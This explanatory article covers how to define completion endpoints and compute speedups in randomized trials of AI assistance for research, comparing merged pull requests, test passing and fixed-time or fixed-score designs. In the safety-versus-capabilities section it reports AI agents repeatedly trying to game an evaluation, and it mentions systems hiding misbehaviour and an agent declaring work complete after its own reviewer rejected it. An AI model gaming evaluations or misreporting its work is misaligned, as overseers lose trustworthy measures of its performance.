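# Deciding When a Research Task Is Finished in Trials of AI Assistance

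## What a completion endpoint does in a productivity trial

A productivity trial of AI assistance measures how much faster or slower people finish their work when they may use AI tools. Many such trials compare the hours participants spend on tasks with AI to the hours they spend without it. This comparison needs a completion endpoint, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for when a task counts as finished. For a laboratory protocol or a small software fix, the rule can be a single line. It is harder to write for research, because a researcher can nearly always run one more experiment, and AI tools change how many more experiments seem worth running.

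### Arms and units of randomization

A randomized controlled trial, a method that comes from medicine, randomly divides people or pieces of work into groups, called arms. It treats the arms differently in one respect and compares the results. In a trial of AI assistance, one arm is allowed to use AI and the other is not. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call such trials human uplift studies in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, but note that the name is slightly misleading because some find no uplift.

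Random assignment accounts for differences between AI users and non-users that careful matching could not. People who choose to use AI tools may be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't, and they may use the tools only for tasks where the tools work well, so comparing users with non-users mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of who uses it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trial designers, treats random assignment as the only credible way to estimate the effects of access to AI.

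A designer can randomize tasks or researchers. When tasks are randomized, each participant lists the tasks they intend to do, and a coin flip for each one decides whether they may use AI on it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this with 246 software tasks from 16 developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Each participant works both with and without AI, so differences in skill between participants largely cancel, and a small group can yield a fair number of comparisons.

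The weakness is that participants know, when they draw up the list, that they will have to do some of the tasks without AI. METR (2026), the research organisation behind that trial, ran a larger one from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Those were presumably the tasks where AI would have helped most, and METR concluded that its estimate of AI's benefit was probably too low.

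Randomizing researchers means that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. METR lists this as an alternative but is lukewarm about it, because it eases the problem of withheld tasks but worsens the problem of people who refuse to join, and it detects effects less reliably for the same number of participants. Its advantage, which matters more for research than for software, is that it prevents one person from carrying knowledge between arms. When tasks are randomized instead, a researcher who uses AI to understand a model on Monday still understands it on Tuesday, when assigned to work without AI. Knowledge can also pass between colleagues, so *Principles and Guidelines* advises designers to randomize whole teams where team members share what they learn.

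The unit of randomization also affects the endpoint. If a trial randomizes tasks, each task must be written down before it is assigned to an arm, so it can have its own finish condition. If a trial randomizes researchers and lets them pick their own work, the two arms may never attempt the same tasks, and no finish condition can correct for that. A designer who randomizes researchers therefore does better to give everyone the same task or set of tasks.

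### From completion times to a speedup

Speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speedup of 2 means twice as fast, and anything below 1 means AI slowed people down. Suppose a trial has eight similar research tasks, four in each arm. The tasks without AI take 10, 14, 20 and 36 hours, an average of 20. The tasks with AI take 8, 10, 12 and 20 hours, an average of 12.5. The speedup is 20 / 12.5 = 1.6.

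Papers often report a percentage change in time instead. Becker and colleagues define it as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

which gives −37.5% in the example. To get from one to the other, speedup = 1 / (1 + S). Their own headline result, that tasks took 19% longer with AI, is a speedup of about 0.84. The percentages are easy to misread, because a 50% cut in time is a doubling of speed. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomized experiment with a tool that generates designs from written prompts, found a 27% reduction in completion time, and that is a speedup of about 1.37.

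Eight tasks are far too few, since dropping the 36-hour task from the example lowers the speedup from 1.6 to about 1.17. Research tasks vary in length at least this much, so a real trial needs either many tasks or a good estimate of each task's difficulty made before random assignment. Becker and colleagues got these estimates by asking the developers to forecast their own times.

### One finish line for both arms

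These calculations assume that the hours in both arms produced the same thing. In the example, suppose a checked write-up takes 20 hours without AI and 12.5 hours with it, a speedup of 1.6. If researchers in the AI arm instead stop at a complete-looking draft, 2.5 hours before the checking is done, their average falls to 10 hours and the measured speedup rises to 2.0. If they finish the checked write-up and then spend another five hours on extra experiments that the tool has made easy, their average rises to 17.5 hours and the measured speedup falls to 1.14. The tool is equally good in all three cases, and the speedups differ only because the researchers stopped at different points.

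METR's second trial had a similar problem. Some developers said that the finished work for a given task differed between arms, in code quality or in how much documentation and testing they chose to write. Some were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to the arm without AI, and one developer finished none of their tasks in that arm. METR judged these problems less severe than the selection of tasks and people. In research, where the content of the finished product is much more open-ended, they could easily be the larger problem.

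*Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming a single primary outcome before the experiment begins and scoring both arms' work with the same preregistered quality rubrics and criteria. It also warns that AI tools can change the task itself, so that a measure suited to unaided work may no longer capture assisted work. The recommendations draw on long practice in medicine and psychology, but the framework as a whole is new and, according to its limitations section, has not yet been piloted.

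One objection to using a single finish line is that a time ratio gives no credit for the extra five hours of experiments in the example, which were probably worth something. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, and asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much time they saved. The two can differ because a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken significant time by hand, but that they would never have built by hand. The time saved then looks large, while the value gained may be small. A completion endpoint measures speed, so it has to exclude the extra work from the timed part. A trial that is also meant to assess value needs a separate measure for it.

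### Open-ended tasks

Some tasks have an endpoint that experimenters can define in advance, even when the work is difficult. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices were given a set of laboratory tasks that together model a known workflow. The primary endpoint was completing the workflow, which 5.2% of participants did with a language model and 6.6% did with the internet alone, a difference well within chance.

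A task is open-ended, in the sense that matters for a trial, when it has three properties:

- The answer is not known in advance.
- Several different deliverables would be acceptable, a deliverable being whatever the researcher hands over at the end, such as a write-up, a dataset or working code.
- More work nearly always improves the result.

An interpretability researcher, who studies how models work inside, might want to find out which components of a language model make it refuse certain requests. Nobody has an answer key, so the experimenters cannot stop the clock when the researcher gets it right, and a fast wrong answer may look like a fast right one. The researcher could reasonably deliver a list of components, a diagram of how they interact, or a demonstration that removing them stops the refusals. If AI assistance nudges people towards one of these and unaided researchers prefer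 another, the two arms' completion times are not comparable, even though both arms did legitimate work.

The fact that more work keeps helping does the most damage to a completion endpoint, and a small model shows why. Suppose a researcher produces work at rate r per hour, so t hours yield rt. Let the value of the work grow with diminishing returns, as a·log(rt), and let each hour cost c. The researcher stops when one more hour is no longer worth its cost, so t maximizes a·log(rt) − ct. Setting the derivative to zero gives a/t = c, or t = a/c, which does not depend on r. A tool that triples the researcher's rate therefore triples the work delivered but leaves the hours unchanged, so the trial reports a speedup of 1, meaning no speedup.

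Logarithmic returns are a convenient special case. If returns diminish more steeply, the AI arm finishes sooner, though by less than the gain in rate. If they diminish more gently, the AI arm works longer, and a useful tool appears to slow researchers down. Real researchers also stop because of deadlines or boredom. But where researchers can choose when to stop, the tool influences that choice, and the measured time reflects both how fast they worked and when they chose to stop.

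AI agents working alone also lack a natural end point. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on research questions whose human answers were not yet public. At the original deadline, they submitted drafts with a completion report in which they rated their own work a "Weak Reject" and listed the steps they would take with more time. The experimenters gave them another 24 hours. Neither deadline provided a usable completion time.

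### Comparing safety research with capabilities research

The endpoint matters beyond a single trial because people want to compare how much AI assistance speeds up different kinds of research. Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, while safety research tries to make them behave as intended and keep them from causing harm. If AI assistance speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research, new capabilities may arrive before the safeguards they need.

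In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for AI companies to track. One is a regular staff survey, which would let companies compare self-reported productivity gains between, for example, safety teams and the teams that run the initial training of large models. Another is a set of randomized trials comparing people working with AI, people working alone and AI working alone, on both safety and capabilities tasks. They consider the surveys an easier place to start and the trials much more effort. They also suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure, since it is difficult to tell whether a safety method has worked if a system hides its misbehaviour.

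If safety is harder to measure, safety tasks will tend to have a different sort of endpoint from capabilities tasks. Many capabilities tasks end at a number on a test, while many safety tasks end when a competent person judges that the question has been answered. Suppose AI cuts the productive part of the work from 20 hours to 10 in both fields. The capabilities task ends when the model reaches the target score, so the speedup is 20 / 10 = 2.0. The safety task ends when an expert accepts the write-up, which takes another 10 hours of checking and revision with or without AI, so the speedup is 30 / 20 = 1.5. A reader would conclude that AI helps safety research less, even though it halved the productive work in both fields.

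Whether that conclusion is right depends on what the capabilities researchers do after timing stops. If they also need ten hours to check that the gain is not a fluke and holds on a second model, their speedup on comparable work is 1.5 too, and the difference in endpoints caused the gap. If a passing score is all anyone needs from them, safety research inherently requires the extra checking and the gap is real.

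The error can also run the other way. An expert who reads a fluent AI-assisted report may accept it after two hours of checking instead of ten, which raises the safety speedup to 30 / 12 = 2.5. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" in alignment research, the part of safety research concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. It describes these tasks as lacking clear evaluation criteria and subject to systematically flawed human judgement, and predicts that errors in automated work on them will be harder to spot than errors in human work. The paper is about handing research over to AI agents, and AI-assisted humans may well catch more errors, but an endpoint that relies on judgement still has some of the same problem.

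One could avoid the mismatch by choosing only safety tasks that end at a score, but such tasks are unusual. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up alignment research, so they work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) likewise gave AI agents an alignment problem with a score. The agents far outscored human researchers, but The Decoder reported that the winning method brought no statistically significant improvement on Anthropic's own production model, that the agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, and that Anthropic granted that most alignment problems are much harder to define and measure. A trial built on scored safety tasks would have matching endpoints, but it would describe only the part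 of safety research that most resembles capabilities research.

Staff surveys also lack a common endpoint, because respondents each use their own idea of what finishing means. People are also poor judges of their own speed. The developers whom Becker and colleagues timed mistakenly believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

### Trials on alignment research so far

A limited search of preprints and the open web in October 2026 found no randomized trial of AI assistance for alignment researchers, and so no published completion endpoint for one. The two alignment projects just described are among the closest studies, but in both, AI agents did the research and people served as a comparison. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), 28 human safety researchers contributed 30 written ideas, which served as baselines and as starting points for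 the agents. Nobody timed those researchers doing the same project with and without AI.

Where people did research with AI, time limits determined when they stopped. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which three teams of four applied AI researchers tried to produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes, with hard cutoffs for each stage. Participants found AI useful for reviewing literature and carrying out specified plans, but found its output difficult to verify and consolidate under deadline. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also gave people AI assistance on safety-related material, but they were not doing research. They were paid online participants in sessions of about an hour.

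The wider field has the same gap. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in the summer of 2025 about 16 uplift studies, 15 of them randomized trials. Six were in biology, and the other fields they name are software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely to be published, for proprietary or security reasons, so an AI company may well have run a trial on its own alignment staff without disclosing it.

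## What merged pull requests and resolved issues measure

Alignment research has no completion endpoint to copy, so a trial designer will probably look to software first. Programmers already have a customary way of agreeing that work is done, which is to merge a pull request or resolve an issue. They developed this practice to keep shared code in order, and people who run trials have borrowed it because it leaves a record.

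### From an issue to a merge

Programmers keep the code for a project in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. Someone who wants a bug fixed or a feature added writes an issue, a description of the task that can be one line or several pages. A developer working on the issue uses a branch, a separate copy of the code, so that unfinished changes don't disrupt anyone else's work. They group related edits into commits, each with a short description. When they think the work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to add their changes to the shared code.

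Another developer, often one of the maintainers who look after the project, then reviews the proposal. The reviewer reads the code, perhaps runs it, and checks that it is correct and follows the project's style. They may ask for changes, and once the author has made them, someone merges the pull request into the main version and closes the issue. From time to time the maintainers package the merged work into a release, a numbered version that people can install.

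Becker and colleagues describe this sequence as a reasonable default but add that practice varies a lot. Some reviewers go through every line, while some contributors merge pull requests without any review, so a merge alone doesn't show how carefully the code was checked.

### METR's 2025 trial

The 16 developers in Becker and colleagues' trial were already regular contributors to large open-source repositories. On average, they had worked on their repository for five years, and the repositories held over a million lines of code. They earned $150 an hour.

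Each developer listed at least ten real tasks they wanted to do anyway, ideally no longer than two hours each, and split longer tasks where they reasonably could. About half of the tasks were not formal issues on the repository. The experimenters tracked those separately, so "issue" in the results covers both kinds. For every task, the developer wrote a short description and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI only after this forecast. Developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed.

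When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers chose the order of their tasks and usually recorded their screens.

A developer worked on an issue until it was done "to their satisfaction" and then opened a pull request. Usually another developer reviewed it, the first developer made any changes the reviewer wanted, and the pull request was ready to merge. For each issue, developers reported how long they took to get the pull request up for review and how long they spent on it after the first review. The instructions defined the sum as the time needed to make the work "mergable into the codebase". Only active time counted, so a developer who spent two and a half hours on an issue, waited three days for a reviewer and then made 20 minutes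 of corrections would have reported two hours and 50 minutes.

This rule leaves out the reviewer's time. If AI helps authors write pull requests faster but makes them harder to review, the measured speedup increases even though some of the work has moved to the reviewer. The rule is still sensible for a trial of the author's speed, but a trial of a whole team's output would have to time the reviewers as well.

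Reviewers had not reached 27 of the issues by the end of the study. For these, Becker and colleagues filled in the average post-review time of the same arm, which was 9 minutes without AI and 15 minutes with it. To see how much this could matter, they instead gave these issues an hour in one arm and zero in the other, and then the reverse. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other. On the issues that had both developers' self-reported times and screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by self-report and 25% by recording length.

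The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. In the trial, AI made issues take 19% longer, but afterward the developers still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

The forecasts also improved the estimate of the slowdown. In the raw averages, issues with AI allowed took 34% longer, but the coin flips had happened to put slightly longer tasks in that arm: developers forecast 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 minutes for the tasks in the other arm. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

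log T = α + β·A + δ·log F,

where T is the time an issue took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is then e^β − 1, which is where the 19% comes from. Because developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, the assignment could not influence them.

The 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools in a particular setting. The developers completed most of the issues in February and March 2025, fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and they knew their own code extremely well. Becker and colleagues say that the result does not imply that later models will fail to speed up the same people. The endpoint remains more useful than the figure because the trial timed a task that the developer had described before knowing which arm it would be assigned to. A short description still leaves some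 room for AI to change how much the developer builds.

### Trials that count output

Many studies of AI coding tools count what developers produce instead of timing their work. Becker and colleagues compare their trial with six earlier studies, which fall into two groups.

| Studies | Work | Outcome measure | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier studies | Exercises set by the experimenters | Fixed in advance | 21% faster, 56% faster, and a 65% higher rate of meeting task requirements |
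| Three earlier studies | Developers' ordinary work | Lines of code, commits or pull requests | 26%, 37% and 55% more output |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' ordinary work | Time on issues listed in advance | 19% longer |

Set exercises have a clear finish, but they are very different from most programming. In the study that found a 56% gain, developers wrote a very basic web server to pass tests they could see, and AI models have probably trained on a lot of similar code. Counting merged pull requests or resolved issues in ordinary work avoids this problem, but these have no fixed size.

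Suppose a developer resolves an issue in 12 hours and submits the code, its tests and its documentation as one pull request. The next month, with an AI tool, they resolve a similar issue in 12 hours but submit the code, tests and documentation as separate pull requests. The number of pull requests triples, but the hours and the work are the same, so the speedup is 1.

In practice a small real gain and some splitting are likely to occur together. The number of pull requests a developer produces equals hours worked, divided by hours per issue, multiplied by pull requests per issue. Comparing work with and without AI therefore gives

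change in count = change in hours × speedup × change in pull requests per issue,

with each change written as a ratio. If hours stay the same, the speedup is 1.25 and the average issue goes from 1 pull request to 1.6, the count doubles, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. A reader who takes the doubling as a productivity gain has overstated the gain by a factor of 1.6. Counts of lines have a similar weakness, because an AI tool may write longer code that does the same thing.

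Becker and colleagues avoided this by timing each listed issue, however many pull requests it took. They also chose not to pay a bonus per completed issue, since that could have encouraged developers to split their work or lower their standards.

### Merged code and delivered software in 2026

A company that sets a target for merged pull requests gives its developers the same incentive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

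He and colleagues checked the other two terms in the formula. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. If developers had been splitting their work, pull requests should have shrunk, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. This is fairly good evidence against splitting, though AI-written code may be wordier than human code, which could make the pieces of a split change longer. He and colleagues say that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

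The tools were not assigned at random. When He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same calendar month, their preferred estimate of the gain fell to a factor of 1.46, and some other methods gave lower estimates.

The company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times over the early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. The rate at which developers undid merged changes stayed flat, so He and colleagues see no sudden drop in quality, though they add that this measure misses many defects.

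Merging a pull request at this company was easier in 2026 than in early 2025, so comparing merges from the two periods would not be safe. A trial that ran both arms at once might be unaffected, because within the same month, pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked developers' work through to release. It used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. When developers used all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

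The gain shrinks at nearly every step from writing code to releasing software. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Developers would therefore appear more than eight times as productive if measured by lines of code, but only 1.2 times as productive if measured by releases. The gain in pull requests falls between the two, and a pull request is still well short of finished software.

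Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code and decide to release it, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. The study is observational, and releases are also an imperfect measure, since a team could deliver more by bundling more changes into each release.

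Differences in measurement may not explain the whole gap between a 19% slowdown and a 26% gain, because the setting also matters. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues conjecture in *Vibe Coding* (2026) that the gains from AI are real on new code and shrink or reverse on old, established code. They note that no study in their review was designed to test this. The company data fit the conjecture, since adopting AI raised pull requests by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the 12% was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

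### Passing tests and being mergeable

Passing automated tests is an easier endpoint to measure than a merge. A program runs the new code and checks its output, so researchers don't have to wait for a reviewer and they know exactly when the result came. Many benchmarks for AI coding agents, which write and run code by themselves, use tests this way.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to merge. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues that grades solutions with automated tests. The pull requests covered 95 of the issues and came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. Without knowing who or what had written each change, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it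 and, if not, gave the main reason.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

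Some of the rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In others, the change had passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem in the issue, so passing the tests was weak evidence that work was finished. The maintainers also reviewed a small set of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution for only one issue. Failing the tests was therefore good evidence that work was unfinished.

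The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing mergeable code. Newer models may also do better. Becker and colleagues reported the same gap in 2025, finding that agents working alone could often build the core of an issue from their trial's repositories but left out documentation and tests or broke style rules. For a trial designer, the size of the gap in any one year matters less than the possibility that AI reduces the work before the tests pass more than it reduces the work afterward.

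Suppose a developer without AI takes 90 minutes to pass the tests and another 30 minutes to make the change mergeable. With AI, they pass the tests in 45 minutes, then need 60 minutes to remove unrelated edits and fix the style. The speedup is 90 / 45 = 2 if the task ends when the tests pass, but only 120 / 105, or about 1.14, if it ends when the change is mergeable.

Merges are an imperfect measure too, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once merged. They rated these changes 90% of the way to mergeable on average, which suggests that most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. The exercise probably exaggerated the disagreement, because the issues were old and the maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally see.

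A reviewer's whims can add time to both arms, which pulls the speedup towards 1, as a fixed amount of checking time does.

### Whether research has anything like a merge

A merge is still usable as an endpoint because someone other than the author takes part in the decision, that person applies a standard the author already knows, the merge leaves a dated record, and the task is small. Research work sometimes has some of these properties.

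In software, the outside reviewer affects the work mostly before the review. The developers in the 2025 trial knew what the reviewer would object to and dealt with it before submitting. They spent only 9 to 15 minutes per issue on changes after review, on tasks that took about two hours, and all of them said they only submit high-quality pull requests.

Researchers get comments from colleagues, but the author usually decides what to do about them. Journal and conference reviewers can reject a paper, but they do so months later and judge the paper as a whole. Research can also take longer to check than code. The human-written changes in the METR sample averaged about 17 lines, which a maintainer can read in minutes, but a reviewer may have to rerun experiments to check a claim that certain components of a model cause it to refuse requests. Maintainers also have a reason to be strict because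 they will have to keep working with the code, whereas a colleague who approves an interpretability write-up rarely has to build on it.

A project's contributors share the standard because they have had years to settle it. Large repositories have written guidelines, style rules and a long record of accepted and rejected changes. Such a standard can apply to part of a research task. For example, someone building an evaluation, a set of tasks for measuring what an AI system does, can hold the code to a repository's usual rules, but those rules don't cover whether the tasks measure the right ability.

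Someone testing a fine-tuning method (training an existing model further on new data) can follow the convention of comparing it with a baseline and repeating the run, but this convention doesn't settle how many repeats are enough. Researchers tracing the cause of a behaviour inside a model have even less guidance on when their work is finished.

A dated record is the easiest property of a merged pull request to reproduce for research tasks. A researcher can commit a dataset to a repository or post a write-up on an internal site, and the time of either is exact. But readers can infer little about the work from the date, since authors often post papers just before a conference deadline, whatever state the paper is in. Even in software, the merge date shows that the work was finished but not how long it took, because the time up to the merge includes days spent waiting for a reviewer. Becker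 and colleagues therefore asked for active time instead.

Research tasks differ from software issues most in being larger. The 246 issues in the 2025 trial averaged two hours each, or about 490 hours in total. The same number of hours would cover only 12 research tasks of 40 hours each, far too few to separate the effect of AI from ordinary differences between tasks. Small tasks are also easy to describe in advance, and a developer can list ten in an afternoon.

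Even in software, this had a drawback. Developers told Becker and colleagues that the issues were smaller than their usual work, so the result may not carry over to larger jobs. Dividing a research project into two-hour pieces is harder because later pieces depend on earlier results. A researcher tracing refusals can list the first day's experiments before the coin flip, but not the third day's.

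## Choosing what to hold fixed: the deliverable, the time or the score

Software developers share an idea of what counts as a finished change, but researchers mostly have no equivalent. The designer of a research trial therefore has to make the arms comparable by holding one thing constant in both and measuring how something else differs. The designer can fix the deliverable and measure the time, fix the time and measure the quality, or fix a score and measure the time it takes to reach it. These designs measure slightly different things, and the same tool can look excellent in one and useless in another.

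### Three designs

A designer who fixes the deliverable asks everyone to produce the same thing and records how long each person takes, so the result is a speedup. This design assumes that any two deliverables that fit the description are worth about the same, and that most participants will eventually produce one. It suits research whose output someone can describe before knowing the answer, such as a dataset with a set number of items or a write-up that must include certain tests. It works poorly for early exploration, because a description loose enough to cover every good answer also covers poor ones.

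A designer who fixes the time gives everyone, say, 16 hours, collects whatever they have at the end and asks blinded judges to grade it. Grading is hard, but everyone hands something in, and the designer knows the trial's cost from the start. If a faster tool lets people do extra work, that work raises their grade instead of hiding the tool's benefit.

A trial that fixes the time and grades the work doesn't directly measure speedup. If the average grade rises from 5 to 6 out of 10, converting that gain into hours requires knowing how long an unassisted researcher takes to get from 5 to 6. The design also assumes that judges can grade different kinds of unfinished work on one scale. It is a good choice for exploratory projects and for any task that many participants would fail to finish.

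A designer who fixes a score picks an automatic measure, such as a model's accuracy on a test, and stops timing when a participant's work first reaches a set value, so no judge is needed. This works only if the score reflects what people want from the research and depends more on effort than on luck.

In a note on comparing human researchers with AI agents, METR (2026) lists conditions for choosing such problems, including a well-defined outcome, fairly regular progress and results that are easy to verify. METR wrote the list for agents working alone, but it applies just as well to people working with AI. Making a training program run faster meets these conditions, but finding out why a model refuses a request doesn't.

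Under any of the designs, the arms also need the same allowance of computing power. In METR's runs, each agent had continuous access to 32 graphics processors, and experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If participants with AI can launch 20 experiments at once while the others have one machine, the trial partly measures the effect of the extra computing power. The arms don't have to use equal amounts, since an AI tool might help people make better use of the same computers.

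### The speedup depends on the bar

Fixing a deliverable or a score sets a bar that the work has to clear, and the height of the bar can change the speedup a great deal. To see why, let q be the quality of the work on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that after t hours it is

q = 1 − e^(−t/10) without AI,

q = 0.7(1 − e^(−t/2)) with AI.

The numbers are invented, but the shapes of the curves are plausible. With AI, the work improves quickly and then levels off at 0.7. Without AI, it improves slowly but keeps improving past 0.7. Solving each equation for the time to reach a bar b gives −10 ln(1 − b) hours without AI and −2 ln(1 − b/0.7) hours with it.

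| Bar | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 hours | 1.1 hours | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.8 |
| 0.65 | 10.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 13.9 hours | never | none |

All four rows describe the same people using the same tool. A designer who accepts a rough draft would report that AI nearly triples researchers' speed, while one who requires a quality of 0.75 would find that nobody in the AI arm ever finishes.

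The result of a fixed-time trial on these curves would depend just as much on its time limit. After 4 hours the AI arm leads by 0.61 to 0.33. After 12 hours the arms are level at 0.70, and after 20 hours the arm without AI leads by 0.86 to 0.70.

The speedup is the same at every bar only when the AI curve is the unassisted curve run at a constant multiple of the speed. For example, if quality with AI were 1 − e^(−t/5), the speedup would be 2 at every bar. There isn't much reason to expect this in research, because AI tools probably help more with writing code and drafting text than with working out whether a result is right.

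A person's work with AI may level off below what they could do alone, even though they can always put the AI away. METR says that if people use AI efficiently, a person with AI should do at least as well as either the person or the AI alone, but it cites the slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured as evidence that people don't always manage this. A researcher who accepts a plausible draft may also not learn enough about the problem to improve on it.

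Suppose, though, that the researcher switches from AI to working alone at the best moment. Quality grows at (1 − q)/10 per hour without AI and at (0.7 − q)/2 per hour with it, and these rates are equal at q = 0.625. The work reaches that point in 4.5 hours with AI instead of 9.8 without it, and the researcher keeps this saving of 5.3 hours after switching. A bar of 0.75 now takes 8.5 hours instead of 13.9, a speedup of 1.6, and a bar of 0.9 takes 17.7 hours instead of 23.0, a speedup of 1.3. The speedup falls towards 1 as the bar rises, even though the calculation favours AI by assuming that the researcher can build on the AI's draft as easily as on their own.

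A trial's reported speedup means little unless the designer also states the quality bar the work had to meet. Ideally, the trial measures the time to reach more than one bar. A simple way to do this is to save a copy of each participant's work every few hours and have blinded judges grade the copies afterwards. The designer can then estimate how long the same participants took to reach a low bar and a high one.

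### Rankings that change with the time budget

The curves in the example cross, and researchers have seen real curves cross too. RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) is a set of seven open-ended engineering tasks from machine-learning research, most of them scored automatically. According to METR's summary of the results, AI agents outperformed people at low budgets and fell behind them at high ones. A short trial and a long one would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about whether people or agents were better at these tasks.

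*PaperBench* (2025) reported the same pattern on a different kind of work, rebuilding a published paper's experiments from scratch. Eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted a few of the papers, and OpenAI's o1 model worked on the same papers for 36 hours. The model was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. The people may have started slowly because they spent time understanding the paper.

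The human side of that comparison was unusually strong. Three people attempted each paper, and only the best of the three continued after the first week. They could also use AI assistants, so the comparison was between an agent alone and people with whatever tools they liked.

Both results are old by the standards of AI, but METR's 2026 note tested newer models. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the least time. METR measured spending in dollars instead of hours so it could add up the costs of labour, AI usage and computing. For each model it estimated an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an agent would make more progress than a human spending the same amount, and above which it would make less.

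Agents running older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and their horizons were about $2,300 and $3,300, respectively. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. People still overtook agents on this problem in 2026, but these estimates are fragile. They depend on a human cost of $2,500 for each 1% improvement, which METR based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses about the rest. If the true cost were $1,000, the horizons would fall to $160 and $120, putting GPT-5.5 ahead. If it were $10,000, they would be $9,400 and $14,400.

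METR expects that at some point agents' returns will no longer diminish faster than people's, and then the curves won't cross. An alignment problem that Anthropic gave its agents, described below, may already be an example, since the agents were far ahead after several days.

None of these studies compared a person working with AI to the same person working without it. METR says such an experiment would be very informative but difficult to organize. The agent results still matter to a trial designer because an assisted researcher hands some of the work to a similar agent, and so may also get ahead early and then plateau early.

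The time limit can also affect the work from the start. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave an agent almost identical instructions with different time limits and found that its performance at the same elapsed time varied significantly with the limit. The agent seemed to adjust how much it explored to the time it had. People surely do this too, since a researcher with a month will read more before starting than one with two days. Copies saved at hour 4 of a 16-hour trial therefore don't show what people would have produced in a 4-hour trial.

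A fixed-time design also needs a rule about stopping early, at least for agents. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven machine-learning tasks, most agents typically used all their time, but OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 used about half on average. One of the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

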